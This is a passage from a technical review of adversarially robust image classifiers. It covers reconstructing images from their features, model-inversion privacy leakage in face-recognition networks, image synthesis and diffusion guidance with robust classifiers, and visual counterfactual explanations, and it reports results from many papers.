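| VGG-16, ImageNet | 100,352 / 150,528 | 18.4 / 21.1 | 0.47 / 0.54 | 0.33 / 0.23 |
| WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10 | 40,960 / 3,072 | 17.4 / 22.1 | 0.59 / 0.81 | 0.25 / 0.23 |

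Robust features gave better reconstructions on every measure, with one exception in this group of experiments. When the researchers added a third training objective, which rewarded AlexNet's decoder for realistic images, the robust version still had better PSNR and SSIM but a slightly worse LPIPS (0.567 against 0.547).

More robustness did not always improve image recovery. In AlexNet, SSIM and LPIPS were best at a training limit of 2 and worsened at 3 and 4, while PSNR barely changed beyond 2. The main text divides these L2 limits by 255 and the appendix does not, but the fall in accuracy on unmodified images, from 54% to 36%, fits the undivided values better. In a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, PSNR rose from 14.7 dB without adversarial training to a peak of 19.6 dB at a limit of 1.5, then levelled off.

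The decoder also outperformed Engstrom and colleagues' search, which uses gradient descent on the pixels, on the same layer of the same robust AlexNet, with an SSIM of 0.36 against 0.18. The robust features therefore contained information that the search did not recover. A decoder for the standard AlexNet also scored better than the search on the robust network in SSIM (0.31) and LPIPS, though worse in PSNR. The clarity of a recovered image can thus depend as much on the recovery method as on the network.

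Rojas-Gomez and colleagues then used the decoders for other tasks, and robustness helped more in some than in others. In removing noise from 68 photographs, the robust version reached 25.3 dB and the standard one 22.6 dB. In detecting CIFAR-10 images from unfamiliar classes, the average area under the ROC curve (0.5 for guessing) rose only from 0.580 with the standard version to 0.589 with the robust one.

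### Readable gradients or more information

The search of Engstrom and colleagues may succeed on robust networks because robust features contain more information about the image, or only because their gradients lead the search to a readable picture. Teterwak and colleagues separated these explanations with a decoder, which does not use the classifier's input gradients once trained. They reconstructed 64-by-64-pixel ImageNet images from the logits (raw class scores) of a robust and a standard ResNet-152.

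The standard network's logits also yielded recognisable pictures, with colours, textures and backgrounds largely intact, so its failure under plain gradient descent does not prove that it had discarded the image. But the robust network's reconstructions were closer to the originals. Four people compared the two versions of 64 images and chose the robust one 76.5% of the time. The robust reconstructions also had a lower LPIPS distance from the originals, at 0.31 against 0.38. Robust features thus seem both easier to invert and able to produce closer reconstructions, although the human test was very small.

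Both networks' reconstructions lost details. The decoder often mirrored the picture left to right, moved objects, altered the background or drew the wrong number of animals or people. Part of this loss probably comes from training on randomly mirrored and cropped images, which teaches a classifier to ignore orientation and position. Reconstruction quality also depends on the layer. Rojas-Gomez and colleagues used WideResNet features that contain 13 times as many values as the image itself, so good reconstructions from that layer are less surprising than good ones from logits. In AlexNet, they needed extra connections from earlier layers to preserve fine detail.

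A decoder can also fill in missing information with plausible detail learned from its training images. Teterwak and colleagues gave their decoder a random input alongside the logits. Changing only this input altered the pose, size and position of objects, and it altered them more for the standard network than for the robust one. This indicates that the standard network's logits specified these properties less precisely.

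Even when a reconstruction is legible, the representation may contain information that people cannot see in it. Teterwak and colleagues attacked images so that the robust network misclassified them, and the reconstructions from the altered logits still looked about as faithful as those of ordinary misclassified images. The change that caused the misclassification was hardly visible in the reconstructions. When they passed reconstructions of correctly classified images back through the robust network, it predicted the original class only 54% of the time, and the standard network did so 49% of the time.

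Many different images can also share a representation, and an inversion finds only one of them. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018) demonstrates this with classifiers that can be run backwards exactly. These networks keep all the information about an image until the last step, which uses some of the outputs as class scores and ignores the rest. Combining one image's scores with another's ignored outputs and running the network backwards gives an image that has the first image's scores but can differ from it in content. Researchers who study model metamers use the same kind of search as Engstrom and colleagues to find images with matching representations, then test whether the images look alike to human viewers.

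Better inversion is compatible with the finding of Terzi, Achille and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Training Reduces Information and Improves Transferability*, that adversarial training reduces the Fisher information in the representation about the input. Fisher information measures how strongly small changes in the input affect the representation, and adversarial training is designed to weaken that effect. A network can respond less to small changes and still encode shapes and colours well enough for someone to reconstruct them.

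### Robustness and the privacy of training data

Rojas-Gomez and colleagues noted that easily decoded features could be a security problem. The experiments above started from the representation of a particular image, whereas model inversion attacks use the trained model to reconstruct recognisable likenesses of the people or objects in its private training data. Such attacks may reveal more if a robust model relies on features that people can recognise.

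Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026), in *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy*, tested this on 18 face-recognition networks, some undefended and some protected by three existing privacy defences. They measured leakage as the share of reconstructed faces that a separate classifier assigned to the right person. Accuracy on unmodified images and under three very weak attacks together predicted leakage with a pseudo-R² of 0.95, where 1 would be a perfect fit. The better-protected models were generally easier to fool. The close fit is weaker evidence than it seems, however, because the analysis fitted five coefficients to only 18 models. None of these models withstood an ordinary attack with ε = 8/255, so the relationship concerned small differences among models that were not robust in the usual sense.

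A randomised experiment gives stronger evidence of a causal link. Torp and colleagues trained ten networks and randomly chose half of them for a procedure that reverses the aim of adversarial training by rewarding networks for relying on predictive patterns too faint for people to notice. With this procedure, the share of recognisable reconstructions fell from 84% to 6.5%. Memorisation did not explain leakage well. Networks that had memorised randomly assigned labels resisted reconstruction, while networks trained with more than 97% of each image's pixels deleted still leaked recognisable faces.

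The original relationship did not hold for defences that disrupt the gradients an attacker relies on. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* revisited these exceptions with stronger attacks. It covered 13 kinds of model, including nine privacy defences and two strengths of adversarial training, across two architectures and two face datasets. The researchers fitted the relationship on undefended models and the three original defences, then used it to predict leakage for the other defences and training methods, except one deliberately non-robust method. The pseudo-R² on these held-out models was 0.60 with the usual attack and evaluation, and 0.74 with stronger attacks and an adversarially trained classifier to judge the results.

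Whether adversarial training itself appears to increase leakage depends heavily on which classifier evaluates the reconstructions. For one architecture and dataset under the usual attack, the standard classifier recognised 82% of reconstructions from the undefended network, compared with 68% and 43% from the two adversarially trained ones. The robust classifier recognised 46%, 93% and 90% of the same images. Each classifier may favour reconstructions built from the kind of features it uses, and the study does not treat either as ground truth. A third measure, distance from the private photographs in a face-recognition network's feature space, did not rank the networks consistently.

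Gradient alignment was a much weaker predictor of leakage than robustness was. The researchers scored how closely each model's gradients during an attack followed the directions in which an image generator can change a face. Predicting leakage from this score gave a pseudo-R² of only 0.09 on the held-out models. Some defended models leaked little under the usual attack even though their gradients visibly traced eyes, noses and mouths. These models leaked far more under a stronger attack.

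The risk also depends on what an attacker can access. These experiments assumed full access to the trained model. *Robust Privacy* (2026) considers an attacker who can see only the predicted labels, and argues that robustness can then protect privacy. If the label is constant in a region around an image, the attacker learns nothing from small changes within that region. The proposed system creates this stability at query time by taking a majority vote over noisy copies of the image, much as randomized smoothing does. It can therefore limit what an attacker learns from the labels even if the network's internal features would allow a good reconstruction.

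## Generating and editing images with a robust classifier

A robust classifier can generate a new image from only a target class and a starting point, whereas feature inversion starts from the representation of an existing image. Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, turned large targeted attacks into a general method for generating and editing images. They trained one ResNet-50 for each dataset, with default settings, against L2 attacks. They added no second network and no penalty for unnatural-looking images.

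### From a random seed to an image

Raising a class score by gradient steps is deterministic, so the same starting image always leads to the same result. Variety has to come from the starting images, which Santurkar and colleagues drew at random:

1. For a class y, compute the mean μ of its training images and the covariance Σ, which records how their pixel values vary together.
2. Draw a seed x₀ from the normal distribution with this mean and covariance.
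3. Run targeted PGD from x₀ to lower the classifier's loss for y, staying within an L2 distance ε of the seed.

The generated image is therefore

x = the x′ with ‖x′ − x₀‖₂ ≤ ε that minimises L(x′, y), where x₀ ~ N(μ, Σ)

A seed has the typical colours and layout of its class but no sharp shapes, because a Gaussian captures only averages and pairwise correlations. The covariance matrix for a 224-by-224-pixel colour image would have more than 22 billion entries, so the researchers fitted the Gaussians to images at a quarter of the resolution and enlarged the seeds.

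On ImageNet, synthesis used 60 steps with ε = 40, about 13 times the limit used in training. Randomly chosen samples showed recognisable features of many classes, although the classifier labelled only 45% of ImageNet images correctly. Synthesis may not require such a large loss of accuracy. *MAGIC* (2022) describes mask-guided image synthesis using a "quasi-robust" classifier, which keeps high accuracy because its training allowed only small perturbations.

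### Editing with the same classifier

With small changes to the objective, the same procedure edits existing images. For inpainting, which fills in a missing region, Santurkar and colleagues minimised

L(x′, y) + λ‖(x − x′) ⊙ (1 − m)‖₂

Here x is the damaged image, and the mask m is 1 inside the missing region and 0 elsewhere. The symbol ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication, so the second term penalises changes outside the region. The first term fills the region with features of class y, and the classifier can usually predict y from the damaged image. Some filled regions looked plausible but differed from the original, and others were clearly wrong.

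To translate horses into zebras, the researchers trained a robust classifier on those two classes alone, then modified each horse image to raise the classifier's zebra score. They did the same for apples and oranges and for summer and winter landscapes. The method needs no matched pairs of images, but it changes whatever the classifier has learned to associate with a class. A horse-and-zebra classifier trained with L-infinity attacks appeared to associate horses with blue sky, and its translations were not plausible.

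The super-resolution method enlarged a small picture, then changed it to raise the robust classifier's score for its class while keeping it close to the enlarged version. The improvement was mostly visual. On Restricted ImageNet pictures enlarged eightfold, the PSNR was 21.53 dB, compared with 21.30 dB for bicubic interpolation, a standard way of enlarging images. That is a squared error only about 5% lower. The results looked sharper around the object but also blocky, because the search started from a crude enlargement.

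The process can also start from a hand-drawn sketch instead of a random seed. Raising the score of an animal class then adds realistic detail to the drawing. For finer control, Santurkar and colleagues raised a single coordinate of the representation R(x) and penalised changes outside a selected region, which let a user paint grass or sky onto part of a photograph.

### What the Inception Score rewards

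The Inception Score measures generated images with a separate ImageNet classifier called Inception:

IS = exp( average over generated images x of KL( p(y|x) ‖ p(y) ) )

Here p(y|x) is Inception's predicted class distribution for one image, p(y) is the average of these predictions over all the generated images, and the KL divergence measures how much the two distributions differ. The score is high when Inception assigns a high probability to one class for each image and the predictions cover many classes evenly. It does not compare the generated images with real ones.

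The Fréchet Inception distance (FID) compares generated images with real ones. It fits one Gaussian to Inception's internal features for the real images and another to those for the generated images, then measures the distance between the two Gaussians, so a lower FID is better.

On ImageNet, the robust classifier's images had an Inception Score of 259.0, higher than the 233.1 of BigGAN, then a leading generative adversarial network. But their FID was much worse, at 36.0 against 7.4. Santurkar and colleagues attribute this discrepancy to the images being essentially adversarial examples, which often transfer to other networks and produce confident predictions there. Confident predictions raise the Inception Score, and they are almost exactly what the method maximises. The score also requires a spread of classes, which the images had because the researchers generated equally many per class.

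This advantage does not guarantee a high score. On CIFAR-10, the robust classifier scored 7.5, below both BigGAN (9.22) and the older WGAN-GP (8.4). But the advantage does make the ImageNet result weak evidence of realism. FID is more informative, although it also depends on Inception's features, which a classifier's gradient could influence too.

A robust classifier alone already had a far worse FID than dedicated generators in 2019. *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis* (Dhariwal and Nichol, 2021) reported an FID of 3.94 at 256 by 256 pixels, and generators have improved considerably since then, so a robust classifier alone is not a practical alternative to a current generator. Later researchers have mostly used robust classifiers to improve another model's output.

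### Refining the output of other generators

*BIGRoC* (Ganz and Elad, 2021) starts from an image made by any generator and modifies it with targeted PGD to raise a robust classifier's confidence in the intended class. The method needs no access to the generator. If the generator does not use class labels, the classifier assigns the label, with a correction that keeps the assignments balanced across classes.

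The L2 limit has to be small enough to preserve the image and large enough to improve it. L-infinity limits worked worse, because they allow every pixel to change and so can alter the whole structure of the picture. Ganz and Elad used one publicly available robust ResNet-50 per dataset for all generators. Some of their results are:

| Generator and dataset | FID before / after | Inception Score before / after |
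|---|---|---|
| Variational autoencoder, CIFAR-10 | 152.04 / 88.68 | 3.05 / 6.27 |
| Conditional GAN, CIFAR-10 | 29.26 / 8.89 | 6.95 / 8.57 |
| Diff BigGAN, CIFAR-10 | 4.37 / 3.95 | 9.48 / 9.61 |
| BigGAN-deep, ImageNet at 128 pixels | 6.02 / 5.71 | 145.83 / 226.17 |
| Guided diffusion, ImageNet at 128 pixels | 2.97 / 2.53 | 141.37 / 169.73 |
| Guided diffusion, ImageNet at 256 pixels | 3.94 / 3.63 | 215.84 / 260.02 |

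The BigGAN-deep result illustrates the bias of the Inception Score, which rose by 55% while FID improved by only 5%.

Ganz and Elad also showed people 100 pairs of original and refined diffusion images and asked which looked better. Of 1,038 answers, 56% were for the refined image, 19% for the original and the rest for neither. The refined version received the most votes in 83 of the 100 pairs. Refinement mainly sharpened edges and textures and raised contrast, which people may simply find attractive. Ganz and Elad did not ask whether the images were realistic or showed the intended class.

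The researchers tested whether robustness mattered by refining the same 50,000 diffusion images with different classifiers. A standard ResNet-50 worsened the FID from 2.97 to 3.19, while the robust one improved it to 2.53. The diffusion model's own classifier, trained on noisy images, reached 2.77. But with images from the weaker WGAN-GP generator, a standard classifier also lowered the FID, from 22.32 to 19.71. Robust classifiers lowered it further, to 15.87 for the one trained with the largest ε. FID cannot show whether the standard classifier added some real class features or merely shifted Inception's features, as an adversarial perturbation can.

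### Guiding a diffusion model

A classifier can also influence an image while a diffusion model is generating it. Each intermediate image xₜ is a mixture of picture and noise. To generate a member of class y, the model needs the score of the images in that class. Bayes' rule gives

log p(xₜ|y) = log p(xₜ) + log p(y|xₜ) − log p(y)

The last term does not depend on the image and disappears when one takes the gradient. The score for the class is therefore the unconditional score plus the gradient of a classifier's log-probability. Classifier guidance, which Dhariwal and Nichol introduced, adds a weight s:

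guided score = ∇ log p(xₜ) + s · ∇ log p(y|xₜ)

All gradients are with respect to xₜ. A larger s makes the images more typical of the class but less varied. The classifier has to work on noisy images, so it is trained on them and takes the noise level as an additional input.

Kawar, Ganz and Elad (2022) argue in *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* that ordinary training does not make this gradient reliable. They repeat Srinivas and Fleuret's proof that a standard classifier's gradients can be arbitrary. The proof adds the same function g(x) to every class score.

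But that proof does not show a problem for guidance, which uses the gradient of the log-probability. If hᵧ is the score for class y, then

log p(y|x) = hᵧ + g − log Σⱼ exp(hⱼ + g) = hᵧ − log Σⱼ exp(hⱼ)

and g cancels. A weaker argument still holds. Ordinary training rewards accurate probabilities, and a function can have nearly correct values with very wrong slopes. Adding 0.01·sin(1000u) to a log-probability, where u is the position along some direction in pixel space, changes its value by at most 0.01 but its slope by up to 10. Adversarial training penalises such ripples if an attacker can exploit them.

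In *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2022), Jonathan Ho and Tim Salimans suggest that guidance by a classifier's gradient might improve metrics based on the Inception network without improving the pictures, because it resembles an adversarial attack on an image classifier. Their alternative needs no classifier and combines the score estimates of a class-conditional diffusion model and an unconditional one.

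Kawar and colleagues kept the classifier and made it robust. During training, they added diffusion noise to each image and then attacked it with up to seven PGD steps within an L2 limit of 0.5. They stopped each attack as soon as it succeeded, because full attacks on very noisy images could overwhelm the classifier early in training. They then guided a diffusion model that already received the class label, on ImageNet at 128 by 128 pixels:

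| Measure | No guidance | Standard classifier | Robust classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| FID (lower is better) | 5.91 | 2.97 | 2.85 |
| Precision (realism) | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Recall (variety) | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.56 |

Most of the improvement in FID came from guidance, and robustness added little. The table uses the best weight for each classifier, s = 0.5 for the standard one and s = 1 for the robust one. With s = 1 for both classifiers, the robust one had higher precision (0.82 against 0.80) and higher recall (0.56 against 0.53). On CIFAR-10 the best FIDs were almost the same, at 7.58 with the robust classifier, 7.62 with the standard one and 7.67 without guidance. The differences may be small partly because the "standard" classifier was trained on noisy images, and Kaur and colleagues had found that such training improves gradient alignment.

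Participants also showed a modest preference for robust guidance. Kawar and colleagues generated 200 pairs of images from the same random seeds and asked people which image was more realistic and better matched the class name. Of 5,018 answers, 40.4% favoured the image guided by the robust classifier and 32.4% the one guided by the standard classifier.

*GradCheck* (2024) provides evidence that better handling of the gradient can replace some of this training. It uses "robust" to describe a classifier trained on noisy images rather than on attacks. Without modifications, guidance from this classifier gave an FID about 100 points lower than guidance from one trained only on clean images. The researchers then applied the clean-image classifier to the diffusion model's estimate of the finished picture and smoothed its gradients across steps with Adam, a common optimiser. This reduced its FID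 to about 24, lower than that of the unmodified robust classifier. The guiding classifier also recognised almost 86% of the resulting images as the target class, but this measure is partly circular. *Diffusion Classifier Guidance for Non-robust Classifiers* (2025) also uses this kind of measure, but adds a separate FID for each target class to show whether the images resemble real members of that class.

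### Correcting a flow model

A flow model generates an image by moving a sample of noise along a learned velocity field. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* corrects errors in this process with a robust classifier that doesn't use object classes. The researchers ran the flow backwards from real images and recorded the intermediate states. If the flow is reversible, running it forwards from any of these states leads back to a real image. The researchers trained the classifier to distinguish these states from the ones the model reaches from noise. During generation, the classifier's gradient pushes a sample towards the states that lead to real images.

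The researchers trained the classifier on adversarial examples and used an additional loss to teach its gradient to point from a slightly noised state back towards the clean one. Further corrections improved the images inconsistently without adversarial training, and the gradients were too small to help without the additional loss. The gradient was therefore useful partly because the researchers trained it directly, and not only because the classifier was robust.

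On CIFAR-10, five corrections lowered the FID from 4.34 to 3.47 and raised the number of network evaluations from 40 to 50. The uncorrected flow needed 60 evaluations to reach the same FID, about a fifth more. A corrector that estimated the score directly reached 3.45 with only 41 evaluations, and the researchers used only this corrector on ImageNet. The classifier did better than the score model when the corrector and the flow ran in parallel to save time, with an FID of 3.59 compared with 4.08.

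### Recognisable pictures from standard models

The results so far might suggest that only robust models can produce recognisable images by plain gradient ascent. Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, obtained such images from standard models by changing how the search represents the picture. They used CLIP and maximised the similarity between an image and a written description. Instead of changing the pixels directly, they built the image from components Pᵣ of different sizes:

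image = ½ + ½ tanh( Σᵣ resize(Pᵣ) )

The components range in size from a single pixel to 224 by 224 pixels. The search optimises them all at once. It enlarges each one to full size, adds them up, and applies the tanh function to keep the result within the valid range of pixel values.

This favours broad changes over fine noise. The single-pixel component affects the whole image, so its gradient, ignoring the tanh, is the sum of the gradients at all 50,176 pixel positions. That sum is 50,176 times as large as one pixel's gradient if they all have the same size and sign, but typically only about 224 times as large if their signs are random. Changes that are consistent across a region therefore grow much faster than pixel-level noise. The resulting images had the balance of coarse and fine detail typical of natural photographs.

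At each of 100 steps, Fort and Whitaker also averaged the gradient over 32 copies of the image, which they had randomly shifted and added noise to. Optimising the pixels directly gave adversarial-looking patterns. Adding the altered copies and an ensemble of three CLIP models gave some structure but no coherent picture. Coherent pictures appeared only when they also used the components of different sizes. They say that neither these components nor the altered copies were sufficient alone, but that one CLIP model was enough in place of the ensemble.

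Fort and Whitaker did not train CLIP to be robust, but they averaged its gradients over noisy copies of the image, as SmoothGrad does, so their search followed a smoothed version of CLIP. This makes their method closer to using a robust model than it first appears.

Robust training is therefore not necessary for producing recognisable images from a model that wasn't trained to generate them. Building assumptions about natural images into the search can provide much of the same benefit. Santurkar and colleagues also used such assumptions, since their seeds already had the colours and layout of the target class. Robust classifiers differ because their gradients add recognisable features without a special image representation or averaging over altered copies.

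It is less clear how far the result extends to other standard models. Fort and Whitaker suggest that all models of this kind contain "seeds of generation", but they generated their pictures from text with CLIP, not with classifiers trained on a fixed list of labels. Some CLIP models worked badly for no obvious reason. They also reported no FID, Inception Score or viewer ratings, and did not use their search to compare standard and robust versions of the same classifier. That comparison would show how much robustness still adds when the search favours natural-looking images.

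## Counterfactual images that explain a classifier's decision

A visual counterfactual explanation is the smallest meaningful change to an image that would make a classifier choose another class. For a photograph that a network labels "cougar", the explanation for "cheetah" might be the same animal in the same pose with spots. Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, set three demands for such an image:

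- Validity: the classifier assigns it to the target class with high probability.
- Closeness: it differs from the original only as far as the change of class requires.
- Realism: it looks like a natural image.

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, who introduced counterfactual explanations in 2017, wrote the first two demands as one optimisation problem. With x₀ for the original, t for the target class and d for a distance, they minimised

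L(x, t) + λ·d(x, x₀)

Finding a counterfactual image is almost the same problem as making a targeted adversarial attack. For a standard classifier, the search therefore tends to end at an adversarial example, which is close to the original image and gets the target label but doesn't show a person any of the features behind the decision.

An adversarial example can pass a crude test of realism because it looks almost the same as the original image. FID has this weakness, since it gives better scores to methods that barely alter the image. Several researchers have adjusted it, for example by comparing counterfactuals made from one half of a dataset with real images from the other half.

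### Searching in pixel space with a robust classifier

Augustin, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability*, kept the search simple and changed the training. Their counterfactual is the image within an L2 distance ε of the original that maximises the classifier's confidence in the target class. Santurkar and colleagues used the same kind of large targeted attack for image synthesis. After ordinary adversarial training, the classifier can still be confident about images that belong to none of its classes, so the search may reach high confidence before any feature of the target class appears.

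Their training method, RATIO, closes part of this gap with a second term:

average over training images of [ max over ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε₁ of L(x + δ, y) ] + λ · average over unrelated images of [ max over ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε₂ of L(u + δ, uniform) ]

Here "uniform" is a target that gives every class the same probability, so the classifier learns to have low confidence around an unrelated image u, even under attack. On CIFAR-10 with ε₁ = 0.25, the second term lowered the average top confidence on unrelated images from 55.2% to 33.9%. Robust accuracy at ε = 0.5 rose from 65.0% to 70.5%, and accuracy on unmodified images fell from 94.0% to 93.5%. The researchers report that the classifier's confidence in their counterfactuals usually became high only after features of the target class appeared.

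On ImageNet, an L2 search often changes the background as well as the object. Boreiko, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space*, replaced the L2 limit with an L1.5 limit. The general Lp length of a change δ is (Σ|δᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p). If w is the gradient of the target class's log-probability, the change of fixed Lp length that raises it fastest satisfies

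|δᵢ| ∝ |wᵢ|^(1/(p−1))

as long as no pixel reaches the end of its valid range. Under L2 the exponent is 1, so a pixel with ten times the gradient changes ten times as much, and large areas with weak gradients still change visibly. Under L1.5 the exponent is 2, and the same pixel changes a hundred times as much. As p approaches 1 the exponent grows without limit, and the whole budget goes to the few pixels with the largest gradients. The images matched this calculation: L1 changes turned isolated pixels into extreme colours, while L1.5 changes were sparse but visible and mostly stayed on the object.

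PGD needs a projection back into the allowed set, and no efficient projection exists for L1.5. Boreiko and colleagues used a Frank-Wolfe method, which finds the best point s in the allowed set according to the current gradient and moves the image part of the way towards it:

x ← (1 − γ)x + γs

The allowed set is convex, so the new image always lies inside it. Their version adapts the step size γ during the search.

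The counterfactual images explain the decisions of an L2-robust ResNet-50 that the researchers had fine-tuned to resist perturbations in several norms. This network classified 57.5% of ImageNet test images correctly, compared with 76.0% for a standard ResNet-50, so few people would choose it for its accuracy.

### Borrowing a robust classifier's gradient

In 2022, Augustin and colleagues used a diffusion model to explain more accurate standard classifiers. Their method adds noise to the original image up to the middle of a 200-step diffusion process, then removes it. At each step, classifier guidance pushes the image towards the target class, while a second gradient limits its L1 distance from the original. The diffusion model receives no class labels, so class information must come from a classifier.

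With a standard Swin Transformer as the guide, hardly anything in the picture changed. The researchers therefore brought in a robust classifier. Let v be the gradient of the classifier they wanted to explain and w the gradient of the robust one. If the angle between them is at most 30°, the method uses w. Otherwise it projects w onto a cone of 30° around v:

g = ⟨u, w⟩ u, where u = cos 30° · v/‖v‖ + sin 30° · w⊥/‖w⊥‖

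Here w⊥ is the part of w perpendicular to v. If v and w are less than 120° apart, a small step along g raises the explained classifier's confidence at cos 30° ≈ 87% of the fastest possible rate.

This guarantee is weaker than it looks. Unrelated directions in a space of 196,608 pixel values are almost perpendicular, so the projection will usually be needed. The direction u then combines a gradient that looks like noise, with weight 0.87, and one that looks like an object, with weight 0.5. Much of what a viewer recognises may therefore come from the robust classifier, even though the step also raises the other classifier's confidence.

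A test with a random classifier supports this concern. Its gradients contain no information about the target class, so an explanation method should have nothing to show. Yet the robust classifier still supplied meaningful directions through the cone, according to *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (2023).

Boreiko and colleagues asked 18 people to judge the images, and Augustin and colleagues asked 20. The table gives the percentage of positive judgements on each question.

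| Study and method | Realistic | Meaningful features of the target class | Subtle change |
|---|---|---|---|
| First study, L1 | 23.5 | 37.5 | 34.7 |
| First study, L1.5 | 38.2 | 63.1 | 49.1 |
| First study, L2 | 33.8 | 64.0 | 41.5 |
| Second study, L1.5 | 24.6 | 48.4 | 50.6 |
| Second study, diffusion method | 34.7 | 62.0 | 45.0 |
| Second study, Blended Diffusion | 52.2 | 38.7 | 31.0 |

Blended Diffusion is an older editing method that the researchers adapted for comparison. Its high realism rating is partly misleading, because participants could call an image realistic even if it did not show the target class. The L1.5 method scored quite differently in the two studies, so the percentages can only be compared within a study. All the images in the second comparison were made to explain a classifier that was already robust and needed no cone projection. Their ratings therefore provide little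 evidence about explanations of standard classifiers, for which the researchers had designed the projection. As with the ratings of saliency maps, neither study tested whether participants understood the classifier better afterwards.

### Shortest paths through robust features

A robust network can also define what counts as a small change. Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics*, explain a standard classifier this way. They represent images by the latent codes z of a StyleGAN generator g, which turns a short list of numbers into a picture. The distance between two neighbouring pictures is the difference between their features hₖ in several layers of a robust ResNet-50. A path of T + 1 codes from z₀ to z_T then has the energy

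E = ½ Σᵢ Σₖ (T/Nₖ) · ‖hₖ(g(zᵢ₊₁)) − hₖ(g(zᵢ))‖²

where Nₖ is the number of activations in layer k. Minimising E gives an approximate geodesic, the equivalent of a straight line in a curved space. The search has two phases:

1. Fix z₀ at the original image and z_T at a real example of the target class, and adjust the codes between them to minimise E.
2. Release z_T and minimise E plus the explained classifier's loss for the target class, with a weight on the loss that grows over time. At intervals, find the point on the path that is closest to the original and already has the target label, make it the new endpoint, and fill in new points along the shortened path.

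When Zaher and colleagues measured distance with a standard ResNet-50 instead of a robust model, the paths between images faded and jumped between classes. With the robust model, their counterfactuals for animal photographs had an FID of 8.3, against 12.7 for the best of four other methods that search a generator's latent space. The gap was wider on a version of FID built on robust features, at 9.1 against 28.3. Their images changed the classifier's decision 95% of the time, within the 92–98% range of the other methods.

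The robust measures favour a method that minimises robust distances, even though the researchers evaluated some of them with a separate robust network. None of the four competitors used diffusion. The method is also limited in what it can reveal, because its search starts from a real member of the target class and the classifier being explained only influences the second phase. The explanation for a classifier with a strange rule for "dog" could therefore still show an ordinary dog.

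### Whether a robust classifier is necessary

Augustin, Meinke and Hein called robustness "a necessary requirement" for visual counterfactuals, and Boreiko and colleagues also concluded that meaningful ones need a robust model. Both were searching directly in pixel space. Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2023), in *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, obtained them from standard classifiers by attacking through a diffusion model:

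1. Add a little noise to the current image and remove it with the diffusion model.
2. Give the cleaned image to the classifier and compute the gradient of the loss for the target class, back through the cleaning steps to the pixels.
3. Change the image with PGD and repeat, while penalising distance from the original.
4. Find the regions that changed most, and use the diffusion model to blend them into the otherwise untouched original.

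Adversarial noise has little effect in this search because the cleaning step removes it. On faces and traffic scenes, the method changed the decision in at least 95% of cases. It succeeded less often on three pairs of ImageNet classes, in 47% to 97% of cases depending on the pair and the distance penalty.

This refutes the strict claim that the classifier being explained must itself be robust. Robustness may still matter, because the diffusion model and the classifier together resist small perturbations that would fool the classifier alone. Jeanneret and colleagues describe the filter as making the classifier robust without changing its weights.

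Farid, Schrodi and colleagues (2023) also avoided using a robust classifier in *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations*. The difference between a class-conditional diffusion model's noise estimates with and without the target class serves as an implicit classifier. At each position in the latent image, their method compares the direction of this difference with the gradient of the classifier being explained, and sets the classifier's gradient to zero where the angle between them is too large.

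On ImageNet this gave an FID of 14.0, compared with 23.9 for the cone method and 22.4 for the L1.5 method, which explained a robust network instead of the standard one. All three changed the decision in 83–84% of cases. Part of the advantage may come from using a diffusion model trained on labelled ImageNet images, since a version built on Stable Diffusion, without that training, had an FID of 21.0. The pixel changes were also about twice as large as with the cone method, which the researchers attribute to fine detail that the decoder fills in.

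Using a generative model does not by itself prevent adversarial changes. When Farid and colleagues searched directly in their autoencoder's latent space, without the diffusion process, they found only imperceptible, adversarial changes.

### Whether the change comes from the classifier or the generator

Boreiko and colleagues avoided generative models so that the images would depend only on the classifier, since a generator can add content of its own. *Generating Realistic Counterfactuals for Retinal Fundus and OCT Images using Diffusion Models* (2023) gives an example with photographs of the retina. A diffusion model guided by a standard classifier added barely noticeable lesions to healthy eyes, yet it removed the lesions from diseased eyes. A convincing healthy eye may therefore reflect the generator's tendency to produce healthy tissue more than what the classifier has learned about disease.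 Robust gradients, alone or through the cone, gave more realistic lesions.

The filter of Farid and colleagues raises a related problem. It only deletes parts of the classifier's gradient, but the parts it keeps are those that agree with what the diffusion model has learned about the class. If the classifier relies on a cue that the diffusion model does not associate with that class, the filter may remove that cue, even though a developer needs to see it.

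The most convincing way to check what a counterfactual suggests is to test it on other images. Boreiko and colleagues noticed text-like marks whenever they changed a picture into a "granny smith" apple. Of the 1,300 training images for that class, 90 contained a watermark, and 53 of those came from the same photo agency. Adding this watermark to the test images reduced precision for the class (the share of "granny smith" predictions that were correct) from 61.1% to 43.8% for the robust network and from 90.3% to 53.2% for a standard ResNet-50. The robust network's counterfactuals had thus revealed a fault that standard networks shared. Counterfactuals for "white shark" similarly showed grids instead of sharks, and many training images contained parts of divers' cages.

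Methods without a robust classifier have also led to findings that held up outside the generated images. Jeanneret and colleagues saw frowns in many counterfactuals that changed the prediction from "young" to "old". When they photographed one person without and then with a frown, the prediction changed in the same way. They also found that a face classifier labelled an unsmiling person with high cheekbones as smiling, and that red make-up on the cheeks raised its confidence. These were demonstrations on individuals, so they do not show how often the classifier makes such mistakes.

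Farid and colleagues' counterfactuals suggested that a ResNet-50 missed young bald eagles because the birds lack white heads, mistook painted wooden spoons for maracas and confused closed-toe sandals with running shoes. The researchers tested these hypotheses on 50 photographs of each kind from the internet, and the network was wrong 88%, 74% and 48% of the time, respectively. Retraining its last layer on half of the photographs cut the error rates on the other half by 40%, 32% and 16%.

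## Which training methods and attack limits produce aligned gradients

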